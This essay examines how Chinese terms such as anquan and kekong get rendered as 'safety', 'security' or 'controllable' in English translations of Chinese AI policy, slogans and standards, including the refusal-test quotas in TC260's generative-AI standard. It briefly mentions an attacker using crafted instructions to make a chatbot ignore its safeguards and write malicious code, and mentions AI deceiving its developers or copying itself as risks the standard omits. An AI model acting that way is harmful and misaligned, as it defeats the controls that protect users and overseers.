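# Translating AI safety and security terms between Chinese and English

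## The Chinese words and their English counterparts

The Chinese term 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*) covers both "AI safety" and "AI security". The first four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the last two, 安全 (*anquan*), mean both "safety" and "security". A translator can correctly write "AI safety", "AI security" or "AI safety/security", but each gives English readers a different impression. "AI safety" suggests machines that harm people, and often catastrophes such as mass death or humans permanently losing control of the systems they build. "AI security" suggests hackers, stolen models and hostile states. The double form shows readers that the Chinese is ambiguous and that the translator has not chosen between the two meanings.

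The choice matters because people outside China treat such phrases as evidence of what Chinese officials and companies fear. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Alex Colville quotes him in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) but urges caution, because Chinese regulators use "AI safety" for a programme that puts the political security of the Communist Party first. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more hopeful. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he sees mounting evidence that Chinese scientists and policymakers share the worry about extreme risks. Much of the disagreement is about what Chinese writers mean by *anquan*.

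### Anquan and the compounds that narrow it

Chinese engineers know that an accident differs from an attack, but Zhao (2026) argues in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same") that the technical vocabulary has no simple, lasting way to mark the difference, so writers have to re-establish it through context each time. Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, proposes reserving a narrower word, 安保 (*anbao*), for "security". Most writers instead put a modifier in front of *anquan*.

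| Chinese | Pinyin | Usual English | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 功能安全 | *gongneng anquan* | functional safety | Electronic control systems, in cars or factories for example, that must not fail dangerously |
| 网络安全 | *wangluo anquan* | cybersecurity | Protecting networks and computers from attack |
| 内容安全 | *neirong anquan* | content security | Keeping prohibited material, including political material, out of what a service publishes |
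| 国家安全 | *guojia anquan* | national security, state security | Protecting the state and the Party's rule |

Functional safety is the easiest term to translate. It came into Chinese with the international standards for electronic control systems, and nobody in the field takes it to mean protection from hackers. Cybersecurity is nearly as clear, though the Chinese and English terms do not always correspond. Zhao points to three Chinese vehicle standards that use 信息安全, literally "information security", in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in their English titles.

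The term "content security" can mislead English speakers, because "security" suggests an intruder and there may be none. If a chatbot answers a question about Taiwan in a way the censors forbid, a Chinese regulator sees an *anquan* problem, even though the chatbot has not malfunctioned and no one has broken into it.

国家安全 looks easy to translate, but the Chinese term and its English counterparts cover different things. J. Hellström's dictionary entry, Decoding China's *Security*, treats "national security" and "state security" as interchangeable renderings of a concept that includes politics, the economy, culture, social stability and information as well as the armed forces. The Party's hold on power is at the centre of that concept. China's National Security Law of 2015 defines the term as a relative absence of threats to a list of things that starts with the state's power to govern, ahead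 of sovereignty, territorial integrity and the welfare of the people.

By comparison, 人工智能 is a less informative modifier because it specifies the technology but not the kind of harm. An AI system can crash a car, leak its users' data, output a banned opinion or help someone build a weapon, and 人工智能安全 can refer to protection against any of these.

The Chinese term 可控 (*kekong*) means "controllable", and Chinese writers apply it to supply chains, risks and technologies as well as to AI systems. For years, senior Party leaders called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan took the context to suggest that they were thinking more about national security and sovereign control than about the technical safety of the systems.

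对齐 (*duiqi*), literally "to line up", is the standard Chinese term for AI "alignment", the work of making a system's behaviour match what people intend or value. Neither term specifies whose intentions or values the system should match.

### Where English speakers draw the line

English has separate words for "safety" and "security", but its speakers disagree about where one ends and the other begins. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on defending those systems against adversaries. A well-known 2016 paper on AI safety by Amodei and colleagues focused mainly on accidents and treated security as a neighbouring field, while Hendrycks and colleagues later placed many security problems under safety. Some security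 specialists instead count AI safety as a part of AI security. Qi and colleagues worry that, even when everyone is using English, academics may call for "AI safety" rules, meaning to include security without saying so, and policymakers who are used to separating the two may then write rules that leave security out.

The dispute continues. *The Conscience Fallacy*, published in November 2026, 21 months after Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, argues that most of what AI companies and lawmakers call safety is really security. According to the paper, the companies' frameworks enforce boundaries that the developers set themselves, and this gives no evidence about whether the risk from the whole system in the world is tolerable.

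Perhaps the handiest way to define the two terms is by the direction of harm. Safety concerns whether a system harms its surroundings, and security concerns whether the surroundings harm the system. Zhao takes this definition from Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on how to justify trust in critical systems. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a safety failure, while a thief copying the car's software is a security failure. Zhao concedes that the definition is incomplete, because a single event can involve harm in both directions. For example, hackers may break into a railway's computers and disable a train's brakes, and they may get in through an emergency password that engineers added for safety. Qi and colleagues, who make nearly the same distinction, describe such cases as a causal chain from a security failure to a safety failure.

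Other writers distinguish the terms by intent, assigning accidents to safety and deliberate acts to security. Nuclear negotiators have long used this division, and Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, want AI researchers to adopt it. They illustrate it with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob recomputes it to see whether anything has changed. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, an eavesdropper who can rewrite the message and compute a new checksum to match, so Alice also needs a code that depends on a secret key. The damage from noise and from Eve may look identical, but the defences have little in common, and Lin and colleagues see this as a reason to keep the two fields apart.

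Classifying harms by direction usually gives the same result as classifying them by intent, but not for misuse, which accounts for a good part of the concern about catastrophe. Suppose a terrorist asks an AI model how to make a dangerous pathogen, and the model, working exactly as its developers built it, explains. By direction this is a safety failure, because the system contributes to harm in the outside world, but by intent it is a security matter, because someone meant the harm.

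In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, counts both accidents and misuse as safety issues. It reserves "security" for preventing attacks on the AI systems themselves, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a break-in at the building where developers work. It acknowledges some overlap, since the use of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons can also count as a security issue.

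The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and a secure system as one that withstands technical interference. The two sources may not have reached this distinction wholly independently, since Kwan Yee Ng, who co-wrote the international report, has been a senior programme manager at Concordia AI.

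Lin and colleagues find this usage too broad, and they divide misuse by intent. It is a safety failure if a patient relies on wrong medical advice that a chatbot gave because of gaps in its training data, and a security failure if an attacker uses crafted instructions to make the chatbot ignore its safeguards and write malicious code. The terrorist fits their scheme less well than they suggest. Their formal definition of security covers intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and the terrorist attacked none of these but only made a request.

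The English word "misuse" can translate two Chinese words, 误用 (*wuyong*, using a thing wrongly) and 滥用 (*lanyong*, abusing it). Zhao places foreseeable 误用 under safety and 滥用 under security. This rule is clear enough in Chinese, but the English version of the paper translates both words as "misuse", so a reader who has only the English will find misuse under both safety and security with little to explain why.

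The narrowest definition of AI safety comes from *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), an article in Sixth Tone, an English-language news outlet based in Shanghai. The article explains AI safety as human control over AI, and AI security as content security together with the cybersecurity of AI systems. The terrorist example doesn't clearly fit either term, because nobody has lost control of the model or hacked it.

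A translator can also defend either "safety" or "security" for content security. Sixth Tone puts it under security, as Chinese usage would suggest. But if safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and the Party decides what counts as harm, then censoring a chatbot's forbidden remarks about the Party is part of AI safety. Few English readers would think of censorship on seeing either word, which seems a more serious problem than the choice between them because choosing carefully will not fix it.

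### Who makes the English texts, and how

Chinese state bodies write some of the English themselves. The foreign ministry has a department of translators, mostly Party members, who translate foreign policy statements into English. In China Focus' *What's Lost in Translation?*, Mokry compared passages from 91 speeches and policy documents issued between 2013 and 2019 with their official English versions. The differences ranged from minor shifts of meaning to more serious ones. An official translation is therefore authoritative but may still not convey the Chinese accurately.

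TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has also published its AI Safety Governance Framework in English. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reprinted the text as *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025). The title uses "safety", while the first principle calls for commitment to a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". Both words translate *anquan*.

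American institutions produce much of the rest. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, translates Chinese laws, plans and technical standards. An outside language company drafts the translations, and a CSET editor revises them. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, has published translations and commentary on Chinese technology policy since 2017. Interpret: China, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, chooses speeches, articles and policy papers to translate with advice from subject experts. Concordia AI translates Chinese terms into English in its analytical reports.

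These translations can arrive late. China's national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect almost seven months before the date on CSET's English version, 28 May 2026. Until a final standard is translated, people who do not read Chinese tend to work from translations of earlier drafts.

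*The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* compared 335 Chinese texts from Interpret: China with their English versions. It concludes that the choice of which texts to translate shapes readers' picture of China more than departures from the source wording do. Readers of such an archive could therefore get a lopsided view even if every *anquan* were translated accurately.

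Translators handle *anquan* itself in three ways. The most common is to choose one English word according to context, which produces readable English but hides the choice from the reader. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security", so it describes worries about AI's "security issues" in a passage that runs from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, names that most English readers would connect with AI safety. Competent translators can also disagree about which word fits the context. CSET put "safety" in the title of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), where the Chinese authors' own English title had "security".

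The second practice is to write "safety/security". Concordia AI and Sheehan both do this where they find the Chinese ambiguous, and use a single word where the meaning seems plain. The slash shows the translator's doubt, but readers can mistake it for "both" when the Chinese author may have meant only one of the two, or content security, which the slash doesn't convey. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for the newsletter *ChinAI*, told Sixth Tone that in policy documents and industry papers it is sometimes unclear which sense the authors intend.

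The third is to add a translator's note. The note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a draft standard on labelling training data for AI models, explains that 安全 covers protection from both accidental harm ("safety") and deliberate harm ("security"), and that the translator has used "safety", "security", "safety and security" or "safety or security" at discretion. A note tells the reader more than a slash does, but it is lost when somebody copies only a sentence into a briefing. The briefing's readers then cannot tell whether "safety and security" translates two Chinese words or one.

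CSET's note also distinguishes "safety" from "security" by intent, whereas Concordia AI distinguishes them by the direction of the harm. A Chinese clause about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen would therefore be about "security" under CSET's definition and "safety" under Concordia AI's. Both translations would be correct, but a researcher searching English texts for Chinese statements on "AI safety" would find only the second.

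Machine translation does not solve this problem. The *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025) cautions that it will not reveal why officials preferred one term to another, which may depend on what the term means in Party ideology. Translation software has since become more fluent, but it must still make a choice in English that the Chinese author never had to make.

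### Four checks on a rendering

Four checks help show how far readers can rely on an English translation. China's first two regulations aimed at AI, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, are a convenient test case. They require companies to complete what Sheehan translates as "safety/security evaluations" of their algorithms, and a Western commentator might easily conclude that China had made AI safety testing compulsory before ChatGPT existed.

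A translator can start with the risks that a text lists, which are usually better evidence of a term's meaning than the title because a list has to be specific. According to Sheehan, the evaluations were meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or that infringed the economic and social rights of Chinese citizens. That aim does not cover an AI system escaping control or helping to build a weapon.

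The other items in the sentence, the surrounding section and the body that issued the document also help show what the phrase means. *Anquan* probably means security when it appears beside data leaks and network attacks, and safety when it appears beside industrial accidents. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, issued the two regulations, and their other provisions deal with making and distributing material online, which again suggests that the phrase refers to content.

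It also helps to know who translated the text. Here the slash is Sheehan's own and shows an analyst's doubt. An official translation would show which word the issuing body wanted foreigners to read, though Chinese companies have to comply with the Chinese text.

The last check is to swap "safety" and "security" in the Western claim and see whether its meaning changes. If "China has made AI safety testing compulsory" becomes "China has made AI security testing compulsory", it sounds like a rule about hacking and no longer suggests concern about dangerous AI. A claim that changes in this way depended on the translator's choice of word. The swap won't affect a claim based on a risk the Chinese text spells out, because a warning that AI could help someone make biological weapons means the same thing under either heading.

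## "Controllable": from supply chains to AI systems

The word 可控 (*kekong*) combines 可, "can", with 控, "control". Like the English "controllable", it does not specify who has control. An English reader who sees "controllable AI" may well picture a machine that people can correct or switch off. In Chinese technology policy of the 2010s, the controller was usually a Chinese buyer or the Chinese state, and the danger was a foreign supplier. Xi Jinping's phrase for AI, 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe/secure, reliable and controllable"), closely resembles the older 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), which officials used in rules on which computers Chinese banks could buy.

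### Which computers a bank could buy

Chinese officials had been using the term 安全可控 for at least five years by 2013, according to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017). The term entered international discussion after Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, leaked details of US surveillance in 2013. Much of China's internet ran on equipment and software from American companies such as Cisco and Microsoft, and the leaks made this dependence look more dangerous.

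In September 2014 China's banking regulator issued guidelines on 安全可控信息技术, which China Law & Practice (2015) translates as "Secure and Controllable Information Technology". Some products had to use Chinese-owned intellectual property and have a "controllable" supply chain. Suppliers had to run research and service centres in China and deposit their source code with the regulator. The government was to certify 75 percent of the banks' IT infrastructure as "secure and controllable" by 2019, according to the Associated Press article *New Chinese law reinforces government control of cyberspace* (2015). The United States questioned the rules at the World Trade Organization in March 2015, and China suspended them soon afterwards.

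American business groups took "controllable" to mean "Chinese". The US-China Business Council's *Technology Security and IT in China* (2016) treats "secure and controllable" as an ambiguous label for domestic products. USITO's *PBoC Official Advocates for Resuming "Secure & Controllable" Requirements in Financial Sector* summarises an article by Wang, an official at China's central bank, who linked the phrase to local products. Wang proposed tolerating these products' lower quality and security defects in the near term, so a bank's software could apparently have security defects and still count as "secure and controllable".

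These groups had a commercial interest in the matter, and in Chinese usage a foreign product could also be controllable. In a 2016 speech translated in *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (Doshi, de la Bruyère and colleagues, 2021), Xi said that China could import some technologies as long as they were "safe and controllable", and would have to develop others itself.

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information Security Technology* (2018), defines the idea through users' rights to control their data, control the products they own, and choose which products they use. A supplier violates these rights if it takes data or operates the product remotely without permission, or if it exploits the user's dependence by maliciously cutting off supply. The definition depends on the supplier's conduct, not its nationality, though a foreign company whose government might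 forbid sales to China would struggle to guarantee supply.

The phrase remained in use after the bank rules ended. In 2017 regulators proposed testing whether important network products were "secure and controllable". Hunton's *China Publishes Draft Measures*, a law firm's note, observed that nobody yet knew how they would interpret the term. Regulators kept it in a 2019 draft but replaced it with "supply chain security" in the final rules of 2020, according to DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022). The change is fairly good evidence that they had meant supply chain security by the earlier phrase.

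### What else can be controllable

A supply chain is only one of the things that *kekong* can describe.

| What is controllable | What this means | Dated example |
|---|---|---|
| A supply chain | Foreign suppliers and governments cannot cut it off | September 2014: the "secure and controllable" guidelines for banks |
| A risk | Possible losses stay within bounds | July 2024: "risk-controllable" supply chains, in the Party's official English |
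| A technology in use | The state can supervise what people do with it | March 2021: a central bank official explains "controllable anonymity" for the digital yuan |
| An AI system | The system does what people intend | Summer 2024: a Party newspaper calls for "controllability" of large AI models |

Chinese writers can make independence from foreign suppliers explicit with the longer phrase 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), in which 自主 means acting on one's own. Graham Webster, the editor of DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's 2025 remarks about AI, explains that 自主 here clearly means free of problematic foreign dependence or interference.

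English versions of the phrase vary widely. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that set out reforms for the next five years, called for 自主可控的产业链供应链. *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, by Bit Wise, sets the Chinese beside the official English, "industrial and supply chains that are self-supporting and risk-controllable". The Chinese phrase contains no word for risk. The translators may have taken it from the end of the paragraph, where the Party promises a mechanism for assessing supply chain risks. Still, the addition makes the English sound more like ordinary business prudence than the Chinese does. A company can limit its supply risks by buying from several foreign countries, whereas *zizhu* suggests that China should be able to manage without foreign suppliers.

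CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a translation of a study guide from two Party publishing houses, renders the same phrase as "independent controllability". This is closer to the Chinese, but few English readers could guess its meaning without context. The guide says that some key technologies are "in the hands of others" and describes a secure supply chain as one that, among other things, keeps working under "blockades and suppression".

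The Diplomat's *Having It Both Ways* (2024) uses the phrase "autonomous and controllable" to describe supply chains. "Autonomous" is acceptable for semiconductors but a poor choice for AI, because an autonomous AI system is normally one that acts without human direction.

The digital yuan, the central bank's electronic currency, shows what *kekong* means when the state is the controller. Its designers promise users 可控匿名 (*kekong niming*), literally "controllable anonymity". Mu Changchun, who directs the bank's digital currency research, explained the idea in March 2021. A person can open a wallet with only a phone number and spend up to 2,000 yuan at a time without the bank learning who they are. But if data analysis suggests somebody is using the wallet for telephone fraud, the bank can alert the police, who can get the owner's identity from the phone company. For larger payments, users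 have to identify themselves.

The central bank's own English white paper of July 2021 uses "managed anonymity". DigiChina prefers "controllable" as closer to the Chinese, in which the word implies control by a central authority, not the individual. But the less literal "managed" may mislead fewer people. In English, "controllable anonymity" sounds rather like a privacy setting that users can adjust themselves. "Managed" makes it clear that someone else is in control, although it hides how easily they can end the anonymity.

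The clearest example of *kekong* as a property of AI systems is in an op-ed published in the *People's Daily*, the Party's official newspaper, in the weeks after the Third Plenum. In Sheehan's translation, the op-ed calls for technologies for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models", along with research into "frontier safety technology". "Controllability" here is unlikely to refer to reliance on foreign suppliers, since the writer wants engineers to develop a technique they do not yet have. The sentence doesn't specify whether a controllable model obeys its user, its developer or the censor.

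### Xi's sentence of 2018, and its return in 2023

The Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Party, holds regular study sessions at which an expert usually lectures and Xi then speaks. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes a summary called a readout. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, writes that the lecturer may have up to three dress rehearsals, and that the sessions are usually for broadcasting the leader's views rather than working out new policy. The wording of a readout is therefore probably chosen carefully.

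At the 31 October 2018 session on AI, Xi called for work to analyse and prevent AI's potential risks, to safeguard the people's interests and national security, and to "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable". The English comes from DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the readout.

This text only partly supports Sheehan's judgement that the slogan was about national security and sovereign control. The slogan's sentence also mentions national security, but sovereign control, in the sense of keeping core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", comes up in an earlier paragraph about research. The slogan appears near the end of a paragraph on using AI in schools, medicine and government services, and in the next sentence Xi asks for research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems. So "controllable" may already have covered everyday harms to the public. Nothing in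 the readout points to machines escaping human control.

English readers could have come away with a different impression from Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023), which covered a Party meeting that Xi chaired on 30 May. According to the story, the meeting reinforced the need to "ensure the safety, reliability and ability to control AI". The next sentence was about worries about AI systems "outsmarting humans and slipping out of control". The story then turned to a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, released the same day as the meeting and signed by OpenAI head Sam Altman and computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The reporters never wrote that Chinese leaders shared this fear, but the order of the paragraphs suggests it. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) is the same story,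 so it adds no independent support.

The Chinese readout of the meeting does not contain the word 可控. It mentions AI once, in a list of tasks that begins 维护政治安全、提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平 (protecting political security, and improving the *anquan* governance of networks, data and AI). This was the first meeting of the Party's new National Security Commission, as Xinhua's English report, *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), makes clear. The Associated Press story mentions that Xi chairs the commission but not that this was its meeting. It also quotes a warning to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios", which sounds alarming under a headline about AI. In the Chinese, the warning concerns national security in general and comes two paragraphs before the only mention of AI.

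The quotation about controlling AI has another origin. Associated Press credited it to the *Beijing Youth Daily*, an official newspaper, and it matches Xi's 2018 sentence almost clause for clause, including the references to potential risks, the people's interests and national security, and the three-part slogan. Most likely, the newspaper was repeating the 2018 wording as background, and the quotation was mistakenly linked to the new meeting at some point during translation or reporting in English.

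The translation made things slightly worse, because "ability to control AI" implies people trying to master a machine, while *kekong* does not name a controller. But "controllable" would have misled readers nearly as much. The larger errors were attributing the sentence to a meeting whose readout does not contain it and following it with a fear that came from Western scientists.

### The 2025 session

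Xi used the slogan again at the Politburo's next study session on AI, on 25 April 2025. According to the readout, he called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, to ensure that AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable (构建技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系，确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控). Two American translations cover the whole readout: CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) and CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*.

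| Session | Chinese | English | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 安全、可靠、可控 | secure, reliable, and controllable | DigiChina |
| April 2025 | 安全、可靠、可控 | safety, reliability, and controllability | CSET and CSIS |
| April 2025 | 自主可控 | autonomously controllable | CSET |
| April 2025 | 自主可控 | autonomous, controllable | CSIS |

The Chinese slogan did not change in those seven years, but someone who compared only the English texts might think that Xi's concern had moved from security to safety. Webster acknowledges the problem in a note to DigiChina's forum, where he recalls that DigiChina chose "secure" in 2018.

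The 2025 readout also contains both "controllable" phrases. 自主可控 appears in a paragraph about high-end chips and basic software, while 可控 appears on its own in a paragraph about risks. The drafters used 自主可控, the standard phrase for independence from foreign suppliers, where that was the subject, so 可控 in the slogan probably means something else. This is a reason to doubt that "sovereign control" still explains the slogan in 2025, whether or not it did before.

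The distinction is easy to lose in English, as two contributions to the DigiChina forum about the same readout show. The researcher Kevin Neville lists "controllability" beside "self-reliance" and connects both with American restrictions on chips. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute uses the same word when discussing whether the Party would permit an AI more intelligent than humans.

Specialists also disagreed about whether the new sentence on monitoring and emergencies showed greater concern about dangerous AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the remarks Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual for such a document, and that Chinese leaders had not previously described AI's risks as "unprecedented". Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed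 since 2018. She found no mention of large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

"Unprecedented" is a fair translation, but it can suggest that the risks are unprecedented in size, while the Chinese, 前所未遇 ("never encountered before"), is more about novelty. It also forms a pair with 前所未有 ("never existed before"), which describes AI's opportunities in the first half of the sentence. Xi was balancing opportunities and risks, which partly explains why the language about risk is so strong.

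The vocabulary of monitoring and early warning was not new either. The National Security Commission had approved a document on a 监测预警体系, a monitoring and early-warning system for national security risks, at the same May 2023 meeting that Associated Press covered. Wagner and Zhou point to similar mechanisms in 2021 ethical guidelines for AI and in the February 2025 revision of China's national emergency plan. The Third Plenum had also asked for a system to monitor, warn of and respond to what Geopolitechs' *Tech Policy in the Decision of China's 3rd Plenary* renders as "scientific and technological security risks". The request appears beside a call for "independent assurance", which suggests that one of the risks was losing access to foreign technology. The same three steps can therefore be used against a sanction, a cyberattack or a dangerous AI model.

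The ChinaTalk contributor sees a closer parallel in papers that a new Chinese AI safety body circulated at a summit in Paris earlier that year. The papers proposed setting thresholds that would give early warning when an AI system might cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence. If officials took the idea from these papers, the 2025 sentence would be about catastrophe. But the shared wording is weak evidence that they did, because "early warning" was already a stock phrase in Chinese security policy.

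Another supposed borrowing depends on a translation. Singer argued that Xi took the expression "global public good" from a statement on AI safety that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Venice in 2024. The Chinese readout has 国际公共产品, which CSET and CSIS both translate as "international public good". "Global" appeared in Xinhua's own English report, and ChinaTalk calls this a mistranslation. The contributor thinks it plausible that the scientists' phrase influenced Xi, but considers the adjective less important than what the phrase describes. The scientists called AI *safety* a public good, because everyone gains when somebody prevents a disaster, whereas Xi applied the term to AI itself, in a passage about helping poorer countries acquire it.

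The 2025 wording changes Sheehan's older reading, but by less than Singer suggests. Sovereign control no longer fits the slogan well, because the readout covers independence separately. The slogan could still refer to national security, since security officials had been using the language of monitoring and early warning for at least two years. Emergency response implies sudden events, which could include an AI system that nobody can stop, but Xi named none. Wagner and Zhou call it plausible but unconfirmed that the most extreme risks were on the session's agenda, and the Chinese text does not support a stronger claim.

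## Chinese AI standards translated as "safety" or "security"

The choice between "safety" and "security" is easier to check in a white paper or technical standard than in a three-word slogan, because these documents run to dozens of pages and list the risks they address. For several important Chinese documents on AI, the English title doesn't match that list well.

### A think tank's "AI Security White Paper"

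In September 2018 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, published a white paper on 人工智能安全. DigiChina published English excerpts the following February as the "AI Security White Paper" and translated *anquan* (安全) as "security" almost everywhere.

"Security" is the natural translation for much of the paper. CAICT's researchers discuss backdoors in the software used to build AI systems, tampering with training data, and leaks of private information. They also count the use of AI *for* security as part of the subject, and want AI to detect network intrusions, help censors review "harmful network content", and monitor public opinion. An English speaker might call these security applications, but probably wouldn't call a censor's software an application of AI safety.

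Other passages concern harm that AI does without any attacker. The researchers worry about algorithms that nobody can explain and models that cope badly with uncertain conditions. They warn that self-driving cars and robots are still immature and "may lead to security incidents". This passage is about unfinished technology, so "safety incidents" or simply "accidents" would have been clearer than "security incidents", which suggests hacking. They class unemployment and even injuries as "societal security risks". CAICT also recommends improving "the consistency of AI with human values" and avoiding an arms race between countries. The first is close to what English speakers call alignment, which few of them would look for in a paper on AI security.

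The title therefore hid a good deal of material on ordinary AI safety. The excerpts include little about catastrophe. The closest topic is the arms race, and there is nothing about AI escaping human control. "AI Safety White Paper" would instead have hidden the material on censorship and policing.

Specialists who read past the title seem to have understood the white paper well enough. In *Chinese Thinking on AI Security in Comparative Context*, a set of comments on the paper collected by DigiChina, Triolo and Stix described its subject as "security/safety". Justin Sherman, another contributor, pointed out that model defects and biased data also worry people in democracies, and took the paper as evidence against the view that China has no regard for AI ethics. Elsa Kania and Rui Zhong gave more attention to censorship and the protection of China's political system. Their differences came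 from which passages they thought important. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, referred to the document as the "Security White Paper" but still cited its call to avoid an arms race.

When fortyeridania (2017) shared an article about China's national AI plan on the forum LessWrong, in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, the computer engineer Wei Dai complained that the plan's English translation always used "security" in the section on AI safety. Dai therefore retranslated that section.

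Like DigiChina, CSET chose "security" when it translated TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* in 2020. According to a translator's note, "security" suits most of the paper, and the translation "defaults to 'security'" wherever the choice is debatable. It also uses "security" in a passage where the drafters worry that autonomous algorithms might improve themselves, a standard theme of English writing on AI safety. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a translation of a CAICT report, uses "safety/security" instead.

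### The requirements for generative AI services

By 2023 CSET had reversed its default, at least for one important set of rules, TC260's 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求. A company that wants to offer a chatbot or an image generator to the Chinese public may have to file it with the authorities and submit an assessment, and these rules set out what the company should assess. They began as a draft in October 2023 and became a technical document in February 2024. A first draft of a national standard followed in May 2024, and the final standard has been in force since 1 November 2025.

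TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) has that English title on its cover, below the Chinese one. CSET has translated all four versions and changed "security" to "safety" each time. Its explanation, which first appeared with TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) and has hardly changed since, again distinguishes the two words by intent. CSET chose "safety" because the standard mainly discusses "the prevention of accidents or unforeseen problems" rather than "deliberate abuse or sabotage".

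In its account for European readers of how the national standard was drafted, SESEC says companies must carry out a "security assessment." CSET calls the same procedure a "safety assessment."

An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The last column shows the minimum number of test questions a company needs for each group.

| Group | Risks | What the group includes | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
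| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
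| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 140 |
| Failure to meet the needs of special services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 40 |

The appendix on testing in CSET's translation of the final standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The company must write at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums total 1,130, so the company decides what the remaining 870 or more cover. Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the model's answers by hand. They draw at least 1,000 more for an automatic check by keyword or by a classification model, a program trained to sort text into categories. In each check, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company should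 update the bank every month.

For a separate test of refusals, the company writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and testers try 300 of each. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set covers China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question on a sensitive subject.

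None of the 31 risks is about an AI system deceiving its developers, copying itself or helping to build a weapon of mass destruction. An answer that gave a recipe for a nerve agent would presumably fail the test as harmful to health or as content that Chinese law prohibits, but a company could fill its quota of test questions without asking about nerve agents. Chinese AI companies were already running such tests when 17 of them signed a pledge on AI safety.

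CSET's reason for choosing "safety" is only partly convincing. Most of the rules don't concern sabotage, but plenty of them deal with people who mean harm. The February 2024 document tells companies to watch for attackers who feed malicious input to a model, and to act against users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. "Accidents" is also an odd word for much of the rest, since a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about Taiwan hasn't malfunctioned. CSET's introduction to the May 2024 draft describes the standard more plainly, saying that it focuses primarily on "content the Communist Party finds objectionable".

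The standard's stated scope supports the same conclusion. It mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, which would be a poor criterion for selecting the systems most likely to cause an accident or suffer an attack.

CSET's translations also vary in small ways. The February 2024 document requires companies to have a "safety management strategy" for updating their models. The May 2024 draft calls this a "security management strategy", and the final standard returns to "safety". The final translation has a section on "Model Environment Security", but the appendix on assessing it is headed "Model Environment Safety". CSET translated the title of a related standard on training data as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, but in 2026 referred to it as "Security Specifications". The Chinese presumably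 has *anquan* in every case. These variations do little harm, but an English reader shouldn't infer a change of policy from them.

### The sentence about long-term risks

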